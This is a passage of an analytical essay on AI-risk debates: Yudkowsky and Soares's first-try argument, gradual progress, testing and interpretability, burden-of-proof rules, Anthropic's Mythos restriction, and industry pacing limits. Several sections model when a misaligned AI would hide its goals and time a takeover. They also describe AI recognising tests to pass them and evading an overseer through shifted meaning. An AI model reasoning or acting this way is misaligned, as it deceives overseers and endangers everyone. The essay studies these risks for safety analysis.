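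Rob Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares smooth AI progress to the growth of a general's army by one soldier a day. The ruler concludes from this slow growth that the general can never stage a coup. But what the ruler learned by watching the general while he was too weak to win a coup may not hold once he is strong enough.

These steps show that the methods must work the first time, but not that they will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares add reasons for expecting failure, mainly that developers do not understand what goes on inside their models and cannot give them chosen goals. Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. He wrote in 2022 that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a largely favourable review, objects that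 the book shifts between claiming that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence with techniques like today's and claiming that everyone dies if somebody builds it at all. To get from the first claim to the second, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that techniques will not improve enough in the meantime. Harms, who works at MIRI, grants that the book does not prove that disaster is certain.

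### The sharp left turn

Soares has a related worry, which he named the "sharp left turn" in 2022. He expects that as an AI system becomes much more capable, its abilities will carry over to new situations far better than its alignment does. This prediction about how the system changes is separate from the first-try argument, which concerns what developers can test. A sharp left turn would make failure on the first try much more likely, but developers would have only one try even without it.

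Yudkowsky's 2022 list gives a reason to expect the turn. An AI with a false belief about the world makes wrong predictions, and training on those predictions corrects the belief. Goals that match the developers' wishes only in the situations they tested don't cause such errors. The AI can still succeed at whatever it attempts, so nothing in the world corrects its goals.

His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet humans invented contraception once they were intelligent enough. Yudkowsky stressed that human technology arrived too fast for natural selection to respond, and that many features that had kept human behaviour in line with reproduction stopped working at about the same time.

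Because of that example, smooth progress would weaken the sharp left turn argument more than it would weaken the first-try argument. Natural selection had only a few generations to react to contraception, but a developer who retrains a model at every small step in capability gets many chances to notice that its alignment is falling behind. If the lag grows steadily, researchers should be able to measure it and slow down.

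Bensinger doubts that retraining would help much, because he thinks developers mostly apply shallow patches. He describes researchers who painstakingly train a model to behave, but whose training fails when users switch to Portuguese. He also denies that the case rests on evolution alone. He says evolution shows that the link between what a process selects for and what the resulting mind wants is complicated and depends on accidents.

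In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier replies that today's models learn from human writing and so pick up human values and ways of thinking, which natural selection never gave its products. She adds that when chatbots have harmed people, the motives have been easy to understand. Flattery, for example, keeps users coming back, which makes money for the developer. Harms does not think anyone knows a chatbot's motives that well, and he lists several misbehaviours that current methods have not fixed.

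Evolution is a single case, so it is weak evidence for a general law, but a few years of mostly polite chatbots is not strong evidence against one either. Even if progress is smooth, the outcome also depends on whether a model whose goals have drifted would hide the drift from its developers.

### Smooth ability and sudden changes of behaviour

Mowshowitz objects to Google DeepMind's plan, arguing that new strategies can become worthwhile for a system at a threshold even while its abilities improve smoothly. His argument does not require the system's goals to change either.

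Takeover is the extreme case. Consider a misaligned AI that wants control and places no value on anything else. Its chance of success if it acts today is p. Each month that chance rises by g, and each month there is a probability r that the developer replaces or retrains the AI before it can act. If it waits one month, its chance of success is (1 − r)(p + g). Waiting is therefore better as long as

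p < g(1 − r)/r

The table gives the chance of success at which the AI stops waiting, with invented figures.

| Monthly risk of replacement | Chance of success rises 2 points a month | Chance of success rises 10 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | almost certain | almost certain |
| 5 percent | 38 percent | almost certain |
| 10 percent | 18 percent | 90 percent |
| 20 percent | 8 percent | 40 percent |

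In every case the AI's ability rises in a straight line, and the AI behaves exactly as a loyal system would until it tries to take control. If it faces a 10 percent risk of replacement and improves slowly, it tries when its chance of success is only 18 percent. People would probably defeat it and learn a great deal. If it faces the same risk but improves faster, it waits until its chance is 90 percent, and people would probably get no second opportunity. Faster progress therefore makes a useful warning less likely, even without a sudden jump in ability.

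Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page of the book's online supplement, holds that superintelligences do not give them, and that any clumsy AI disaster will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. This follows for an AI that is patient and expects to keep getting stronger, but not for every AI that might try to take control. The commenter who quoted the supplement accepted that a system with a 10 percent chance of success might act anyway if it expected more powerful AIs to come later. In the model above, that system's own chance would not rise, so it would gain nothing by waiting. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals would have much less reason to hurry.

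The philosopher Will MacAskill, another reviewer of the book, suggests that misaligned AIs might be averse to risk and accept a deal with people instead of gambling on a takeover. Bensinger objects that taking control is not always the riskier choice. For example, humans could build another AI with less caution, which would endanger the first one. He adds that an AI has no incentive to keep a promise once it is confident of winning, unless it values promises for their own sake, which he thinks very unlikely.

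Caution of this kind would delay an attempt to take control, and the extra time could be valuable. But a cautious AI would also give fewer warnings, because it would make no early attempts, and it would be more likely to succeed when it did act.

### Whether gradual progress gives people more than one try

Christiano argued in 2018 that somebody always builds a slightly worse version first. If he is right, the last system that could not take control will be almost as capable as the first that could, so developers will already have studied a system much like the first dangerous one.

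Collier argues that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares can claim there is only one shot because they assume that current systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach anyone anything.

Harms rejects that reading. He says the book's position is that current work is insufficient, not irrelevant. He argues that if a weaker AI tried to take over the world and failed, people would learn something useful from that easier problem, but they would still have no experience of an AI strong enough to win.

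Part of this disagreement is about the word "shot". Harms counts only systems that would take control if they were misaligned, so by definition nobody survives a missed shot. Collier counts any serious attempt from which people can learn. Neither definition settles the factual question that matters, which is how much people can learn from shots in Collier's sense about shots in Harms's sense.

Collier made a better argument in the comments on Harms's post. She called taking over the world "a two-place function", meaning that it depends on the opposition as well as on the AI, so there is no level of intelligence at which a system can simply do it. The takeover in the book relies on engineering a virus, and biologists told her that this would take many rounds of slow real-world experiments. She expects a very wide range of abilities in which AI exceeds human experts but cannot defeat humanity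 on its own, and thinks the outcome in that range depends heavily on how people respond.

If she is right, the critical transition is gradual. A developer might spend years with systems whose chance of taking control rises from one in a thousand to one in ten, and some of them might try and fail in public. People could also extend the transition by making takeover harder. In a scenario from Yudkowsky's 2022 list, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make the matching proteins and ship them back. If those companies checked their orders properly, the same AI would be less dangerous.

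But her point is also worrying, because if takeover depends on the surroundings, an AI can become able to do it without becoming more capable. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reports a common complaint that the AI in the book's story has to work too hard, since in reality people will probably put AI in charge themselves. Bensinger recalls that after years of debate about whether a superintelligence could escape from a sealed computer, companies rushed to connect their strongest models to the internet. A developer that gave a model control of its data centres, or let it write the software that monitors it, could suddenly increase the model's opportunities to take control. Google DeepMind's assumption concerns how capability responds to inputs and does not limit decisions like these.

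Collier and Bensinger also disagree about the book's story, in which an AI called Sable runs overnight for 16 hours on a new, more efficient method and works out how to get past its training and escape. Collier considers this a radical discontinuity. Bensinger says that he and his colleagues based the size of the step on OpenAI's o3, which had recently surprised people on a set of visual puzzles, and that the field regularly makes steps that big.

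Collier then asked why the lessons from existing models would not help to contain Sable if it is only a stronger version of them. One commenter answered with an example in which oversight fails without any great leap. A developer uses a humourless overseer, perhaps a second AI that reads the model's reasoning, to control an earnest model. The model gradually develops a sense of humour and starts to use sarcasm. Its sentences look the same as before, but they no longer mean what the overseer takes them to mean.

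The example shows that an overseer can fail during smooth progress, but not that the developer would fail to notice. People watching for the problem could test the overseer with sarcastic text and replace it if it failed. The danger is greatest where nobody anticipated the change, or where the failure removes the evidence that something is wrong.

MacAskill's main objection, according to the passages Bensinger quotes, is that the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when AI systems could help with the alignment work. He considers it misguided to say that a gradual ramp-up has little or no value. In his account, people would first align or control a system slightly below AGI, then use its help to align AGI, and then use the help of both to align the next system. Google DeepMind calls this process bootstrapping. It gives gradualists a reason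 for hope that does not depend on learning from failed takeovers.

Bensinger thinks such help would amount to almost nothing. He expects AIs that are slightly better than people to be stumped, sabotage the work, mislead researchers with confident mistakes, or visibly fail to make progress. He also suspects that an AI too limited to notice that its goals differ from ours would be too limited to do the research. He thinks gradual progress is better only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one.

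His confidence is hard to justify. AI skills are uneven, and a system might be excellent at some kinds of safety research long before it had coherent goals of its own. However, METR found that models remain weak at tasks that call for judgement, and deciding whether an alignment method has really worked takes judgement. AI will probably help most with the parts of alignment research that are easiest to check, but nobody can check beforehand whether a method will hold through the critical transition.

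Even sympathetic readers think the period between near-human AI and AI that could take control matters. A commenter on *The Problem*, a LessWrong post setting out MIRI's view, argues that three years of work with near-human AIs would make it far more complicated to judge whether a takeover was likely. Jeffrey Ladish, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to expect AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, and that people might use the AIs in between to help with alignment. Mowshowitz agrees that this period offers real hope. But he replies to Collier that what people call slow progress is still fast enough to leave effectively one chance to get alignment right, and that people are ignoring the many warnings that come before it.

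MacAskill also worries about speed. Replying to Bensinger, he said he had put the risk of AI takeover at 1 to 10 percent. He expected full automation of AI research to bring three to five years of progress in one year, and gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a much larger intelligence explosion. But he disputes the claim that nothing short of a global halt would make a difference. He thinks that to defend it, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that all the work people could do before the transition, including work done with AI, would be insufficient, and he does not think they have.

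Christiano's confidence in gradual progress was also limited. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and Bensinger recalls him saying in 2022 that he might raise it to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics. He lost the bet. Surprising progress in mathematics does not necessarily mean a jump relative to inputs, but both probabilities imply a substantial chance that the last step, to systems that could take control, will not be small.

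### What Shah concedes

Shah accepts more of the first-try argument than Google DeepMind's continuity assumption might suggest. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he agreed that at some point AI systems go from being too weak to take over to being strong enough, and that safety techniques have to carry over from the weaker systems to the stronger ones. He also agreed that an AI that knew where that point was might do nothing suspicious until it could succeed, and that developers must be able to withstand this strategy.

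He denied that this leaves researchers helpless. The underlying problems, such as overseeing a system that reasons better than its overseers and seeing what happens inside a model, appear before the transition. Researchers can work on them with weaker systems, find out what fails, and improve their methods. If they learn to read a model's reasoning reliably, they do not need to wait until it acts to learn its intentions.

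Shah began to worry about misalignment because superhuman systems might make arguments that people cannot follow, or think in ways that people cannot monitor. He said current systems do little of either, so the success of today's alignment methods is weak evidence about those problems. OpenAI is much less cautious, arguing that most of what a developer learns about one system holds for the next.

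He is optimistic partly because he doubts that a dangerous motive will arise by default. He said developers might well accidentally train models to deceive them, but on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. He would expect such a model to cheat for a high score within that period, whereas taking over the world makes sense only for a system with ambitious goals over a much longer horizon. He knows of no argument that rules out short-term cheating growing into long-term ambition, but he does not expect it. He has looked at the published examples of scheming models, and thinks that in most of them the model seems to be acting out a science fiction villain, or it is debatable whether the model was misaligned at all.

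This reply weakens the case for expecting failure more than it weakens the first-try argument. If a system does not want control, it does not matter that nobody tested it when it could take control. But developers would have to know this from evidence gathered before the transition. Training on longer tasks would also weaken Shah's reason for doubt, and OpenAI had already built a model for very long unsupervised work by July 2026.

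### Capability or opportunity

At the critical transition, the AI becomes somewhat more capable and gains a real opportunity to take control. Smooth progress makes the change in capability small, but it does not by itself shrink the change in opportunity, which would be just as large if the AI had improved only very slightly.

How much gradual progress reduces the risk depends on how much of the risk comes from greater capability and how much from the new opportunity to take control. As an invented example, suppose the chance that safety methods fail at the transition is 30 percent for each unit of capability between the last safe system and the first dangerous one, plus a fixed amount due to the new opportunity. If developers take a step of one tenth of a unit instead of a whole unit, the part due to capability falls from 30 to 3 percent. If opportunity adds only 1 percent, the total falls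 from 31 to 4 percent, and the gradualists are largely right. If opportunity adds 25 percent, the total falls from 55 to 28 percent, which is about half the risk but still intolerable.

Many safety problems arise mainly because a model has become too capable. For example, a monitor may be unable to follow the model's reasoning, or a sandbox may have a flaw that only a skilled hacker could exploit. If progress is continuous, developers can expect a slightly weaker model to come close to defeating the same safeguard first, which gives them a chance to strengthen it.

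An AI that deliberately waits to rebel is waiting for an opportunity to win. Suppose a general would rebel as soon as he could win, and he needs 10,000 soldiers to do it. The ruler learns nothing from his loyalty when he has 9,999, even though his character and his army would be nearly the same with one more soldier. This is why a small final increase in AI capability does not reassure Yudkowsky.

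Developers can place a model in a situation where it seems able to escape or seize control, and see what it does. MacAskill's review relied partly on the possibility of testing models in many different environments, but a commenter on Bensinger's reply at LessWrong answered that developers cannot test them in the environments that matter. Staged tests are informative only if the model believes the opportunity is real. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, so their good behavior in tests is weaker evidence of how they would behave given a real opportunity.

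Tests can provide much less evidence of a model's loyalty if the model can recognise them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model is waiting for an opportunity to take control, and the model passes up all ten opportunities that the developer stages. A loyal model would always pass them up, but a waiting model would do so only when it recognised the test.

| Chance that a waiting model recognises each test | Chance that the model is waiting, after it passes ten tests |
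|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.02 percent |
| 90 percent | 8 percent |
| 99 percent | 18 percent |
| 100 percent | 20 percent |

The calculation assumes that the model judges each test separately. If a single feature let the model recognise all ten as tests, the developer would learn little more from them than from one test. Smooth progress does not solve this problem, because the ability to recognise tests also improves smoothly.

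The other way round the problem, which Shah emphasises, is to look inside the model. Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. Bensinger applies this to the ruler and his general. If the ruler could read the general's mind, he might find the general wondering whether a coup would succeed yet. He could then change the general's thinking until the wondering stopped, but he would still have to hope that the change lasted once a coup could succeed.

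The objection is weaker if developers use the detector only to find the problem and avoid the obvious remedy of training against its results. They would then have to be willing to discard or redesign a model that failed. This would be difficult for a company under commercial pressure, but possible.

Researchers can also produce the dangerous case on purpose, by training a weak model to behave well until it sees a real opportunity and then checking whether another team can detect this. Yudkowsky discussed the general strategy in 2022 and wrote that it succeeds only if researchers foresee every problem that will appear later, reproduce each one in a weak system, and find solutions that still work in a strong one. Continuity helps with the last two conditions, because a weak system that resembles the next one is better for reproducing a problem and testing a remedy. Continuity helps much less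 with foresight. Yudkowsky guessed that if deliberate deception of the developers appeared about midway through the sequence of problems, roughly half the problems would emerge only after AI systems had begun to hide things.

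## How much evidence of danger a developer should need before holding back

If an AI system might hide behaviour that would alarm its developers, they will often have to decide whether to hold back before they have clear evidence. Much then depends on whether those who want to wait must show that a model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe. Miles Brundage thought OpenAI had implicitly adopted the first rule in its March 2025 post, and this objection matters more than his complaint about the history of GPT-2.

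### The burden of proof in OpenAI's post

In the remarks Nolan reported, Brundage wrote that the passage on GPT-2 seemed to set up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and people need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on them, and that otherwise the company would just keep shipping. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. He added that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would be asking what it hoped to achieve by belittling caution in such a one-sided way. Robert Trager similarly thought that OpenAI might be preparing justifications for actions that fell short of its past safety standards, and that it had not shown the new standards to be better.

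The objection misdescribes the post as a whole. OpenAI wrote that it aims to start work on safeguards even when a risk is causing no harm and the model is far from deployment, which is nearly the opposite of waiting for overwhelming evidence. OpenAI also did not call anyone alarmist or set a standard of proof.

But that passage is about building safeguards, and a company can start building a safeguard early and still release the model before the safeguard is ready. OpenAI was much vaguer about withholding models. It wrote that it might one day meet risks that outweighed a model's benefits, and that it would then work hard to reduce them so that people could have the benefits anyway. The only model it described holding back was GPT-2, and it attributed that decision to a theory it had given up. Brundage was right to worry about this, because staff deciding whether to delay a model would find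 only one precedent in the post, which OpenAI had presented as a product of outdated thinking.

OpenAI's rule for starting early, as potential harms "begin to surface", also has a gap. This low bar is sensible for fraud or bad advice, where small cases come before large ones, but it helps little with a harm that gives no small warning first.

### The evidence dilemma

In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma", taken from the first *International AI Safety Report*, for a choice developers face over severe harms. A developer can take precautions on thin evidence, or wait until the harm may already have happened.

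The dilemma applies only to harms big enough to damage humanity significantly. Shah and colleagues include a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity but exclude any harm that happens regularly, such as a fatal car crash, even when a self-driving car causes it. They leave the exact boundary to society, but society has no procedure for drawing it. In practice the developer will decide which of its risks are severe enough that it must prepare for them before seeing any evidence.

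Shah and colleagues put the burden of proof for severe harms on the developer. They say it should decide in advance which scores on tests of dangerous abilities would mean that serious misuse is possible, forecast when its models will reach those scores, and have safeguards ready by then. It should also be able to make a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. For a weak model, the argument is that it could not do severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues warn that this argument may soon stop working for misaligned AI. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards would hold, for example by having a team that knows exactly how they work try to break them.

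They describe all this as a research agenda and do not promise to withhold a model whose safety case fails. The plan also depends on approximately continuous progress, because a developer can have safeguards ready on time only if its forecasts are roughly right.

### When a delay that looks needless is right

Suppose that delaying a model loses 1 unit of value, counting both the developer's income and the benefits to users. Releasing it now carries a 3 percent chance of a harm of 100 units, which the developer could prevent during the delay. The expected harm from releasing now is 3 units, so the developer should wait. But 97 times out of 100 the model would have done no harm, and people who judge by results will call the delay wasteful and the developer timid, as many did when OpenAI held back GPT-2.

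The developer's own experience can also mislead it. If it releases 20 such models without waiting, it has a 54 percent chance of seeing no harm. It would then have saved 20 units and could cite its record to critics. Over 100 releases, the chance of seeing no harm falls below 5 percent, and the average loss is 300 units, compared with 100 for a developer that always waits.

The chance of harm that justifies a delay is the cost of the delay divided by the size of the harm.

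| Size of the harm, if the delay costs 1 | Chance of harm above which the delay is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent |
| 100 | 1 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.01 percent |

A developer that won't delay a model unless it is 95 percent sure of harm is treating the harm as only about 5 percent worse than the delay. That could be reasonable for a chatbot that is sometimes rude, but it is absurd for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, so a developer needs different standards of evidence for the two.

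This rule is easy to abuse, because nobody can measure a 0.01 percent chance, and a vivid enough story about a huge harm would justify delaying anything. One useful check is to ask how much of the risk the delay would remove, since its value shrinks in proportion. In the example, a delay that removes less than a third of the risk is not worthwhile. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, making a similar point in 2019. She doubted that staging GPT-2's release was particularly useful, since others could easily replicate the work, though she thought it might set a precedent.

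### What a trial release is worth

A developer can also release the model to a small group first. Suppose the delay from this trial is a loss of 0.2 units. If the model is dangerous, the trial does 5 units of harm instead of 100, because few people have access and the developer can withdraw the model. If the trial exposes the danger, the developer holds the model back and fixes it, at a further loss of 1 unit. Otherwise, it releases the model to everyone.

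| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Release at once | 3.00 |
| Delay until the model is safe | 1.00 |
| Trial that exposes a dangerous model 9 times in 10 | 0.68 |
| Trial that exposes a dangerous model half the time | 1.87 |
| Trial whose results the developer ignores | 3.35 |

A good trial beats both of the simpler policies because it lets the developer skip the long delay for the 97% of models that are harmless. The trial has to expose about four in five dangerous models to do better than waiting. OpenAI's argument for learning from release is therefore sound when failures are common enough for a small group to encounter. It is weak for rare failures, and weaker still for a model that behaves well when its situation looks like a test.

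The last row shows why Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. A trial that can never lead to a delay takes time and does some harm itself, so it is worse than releasing the model immediately. He also finds it strange to "embrace" uncertainty about a model's safety by deploying it anyway, especially when nobody can undo the deployment. In the example, a trial that the developer could not reverse would risk the full 100 units of harm, and the average loss would be at least 3.2 units.

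He also argues that because AI is improving exponentially, a developer that refuses to respond when it seems "too early", given the effects it can already observe, will inevitably respond too late. Suppose that some harm doubles every four months and a safeguard against it takes a year to build. The developer has to start building when the harm is an eighth of the level it could not tolerate, even though a sceptic could truthfully say then that the harm is small.

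This argument reverses OpenAI's pairing. If progress came in unpredictable leaps, a developer could infer little about the next model from a faint sign of danger in today's. If progress is smooth, the developer can extrapolate from the same sign to later models. People who believe in continuous progress therefore have more reason to act on weak evidence than people who expect leaps.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

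On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar models. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public since OpenAI held back GPT-2.

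Anthropic had much stronger evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. Its staff had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

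Neither model had hurt anyone. OpenAI knew that GPT-2 wrote plausible text but had to guess how people would use it. Working attacks on Firefox had an obvious criminal use, and Anthropic was mostly unsure how much they would achieve against defended targets.

The previous model's two successes in several hundred attempts on the Firefox test would not have alarmed anyone. A developer that demanded strict evidence, and so prepared only for dangers it had observed in that model, would have had no safeguards for the new one. However, Epoch AI later judged the new model to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, so the overall jump was much smaller than this single test suggests.

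Security experts disagreed about how alarming the model was. Peter Swire, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that a large share of his colleagues thought it was pretty much what they had expected. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it succeeded in 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But the institute's tests had almost no defences, which Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

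Others doubted Anthropic's motives. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, described a routine of "scare, hype, release" that the same people had been repeating for seven years. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all worked on the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. Martin observed that organisations rarely lose money by predicting disaster. If a company benefits from sounding the alarm, the alarm alone is weak evidence of danger, and this is the best argument for requiring strong evidence before a developer holds back.

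Outsiders could check some of the evidence behind Anthropic's alarm. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) found OpenBSD's fix, published in March, and traced the faulty code back 27 years. He agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but expected that the caution was warranted this time. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of the widely used program curl, who had recently begun to receive many good security reports written with AI. Most of Anthropic's findings were harder to check because 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed and the company could not safely describe them.

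Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers less committed to safety. Its restriction was therefore valuable only if defenders used the delay well. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. OpenAI's nine-month delay of GPT-2 had not produced a working defence, but the Glasswing partners could start repairing software immediately.

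Anthropic also planned to try new safeguards on a forthcoming Claude Opus model, which would pose less risk, before widely releasing models as strong as Mythos. This is standard iterative deployment, so Anthropic's caution relied on the assumption that progress is continuous. The company then widened access in steps. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models.

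Anthropic took great care with a model because of what its own tests showed, without assuming that AGI would arrive in a leap. OpenAI's 2025 scheme does not account for this decision.

### Acting on a forecast

In November Anthropic went further and relied on a forecast. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and on what it expected of future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

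This rule requires far less than overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. It depends on the assumption of continuous progress, since a company that expected progress to jump at random could not justify the forecast the rule requires. The rule's weakness is that the company makes the forecast itself. A developer that wanted to avoid triggering its own threshold could forecast less progress, and outsiders would find it very hard to prove that the forecast was dishonest.

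Reaching a threshold does not slow development by itself. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced two steps that would. One was a delay to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, which *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports was at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and he stressed that no specific security incident had prompted the delay. By contrast, OpenAI's pause earlier in the year came after AI agents had compromised its research systems.

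Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. A fixed wait has a larger effect as research gets faster. It makes the cycle about 6 percent longer if each generation of models takes eight months to build, and 47 percent longer if each takes one month. If every model must wait before it helps to build its successor, there can be no more than 26 generations a year, however good the AI researchers become. In the notation used earlier, the rule limits dx/dt, which Google DeepMind's continuity assumption does not.

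Fourteen days is a short time to gather evidence. METR published its review of the risks from Anthropic's July models 16 weeks after the date it covered. The company's staff can work faster than outsiders, but a danger that takes a month of real use to appear will not show up in two weeks.

### Limits that a developer may pass only with safeguards

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal for the whole industry. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and said a developer should have to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold. The limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety methods and as human abilities grew.

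The new proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, which would stop at each threshold unless it could show that continuing was safe. In 2025 OpenAI had written as if it would normally release its systems, with unacceptable risk as a possible exception. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

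Altman and Brockman's stated reason for shared limits does not depend on the discontinuous view, although the 2025 post, read literally, would make their call a return to that view, since it treats great caution as a product of it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as writing that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were "vastly beyond our understanding", might also be beyond our control. Their worry was how capable AI becomes, and AI can reach that level through smooth progress as well as through sudden jumps. Setting limits at successive levels of capability even presupposes fairly smooth progress. If one training run could carry a developer past three limits at once, the developer would find out only afterwards.

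The caution that OpenAI had linked to sudden AGI returned without the theory that AGI would arrive suddenly. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 partly as practice and to set a precedent, and agreeing on limits before anyone needs them would still serve that purpose.

One weakness of the proposal is that somebody has to judge whether the developer has met the burden of proof. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the two principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a limit that rises as safeguards improve can still stop a developer whose safeguards haven't improved. But if a developer decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient, the limit restrains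 it only as much as it chooses.

A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki had proposed pretraining loss as the measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Under his proposal, developers would not cross a first limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He has since told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point", which is very close to Mowshowitz's condition.

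The speed of progress would put pressure on any such limit. Models began doing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities from about 0.70. Crossing that gap would take nearly three years at the pace of OpenAI's models up to early 2026, but less than five months at their pace since then. That would leave little time to invent a way of monitoring a new kind of system, test it and persuade others that it works.

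Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of pacing, offered to collaborate, and wrote that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he saw serious problems with basing a limit on loss, which does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

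Kaplan also thought developers could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making the model any weaker. His most serious objection was that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of environments where they earn rewards for completing tasks, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore slow AI progress while making the resulting systems less safe.

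He would keep loss as one measure and add the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is closest to what Yudkowsky worries about, and also the hardest to measure, since a model that is good at it might hide that skill from its testers.

Outsiders cannot check the figures either, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Kaplan's post, unlike either OpenAI essay, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Amodei wants legislation to require this, and Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) includes giving evaluators the same access as employees among its proposed principles. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows the limits of this arrangement, since other outsiders received the conclusion of people who had seen the evidence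 but could not examine it themselves.
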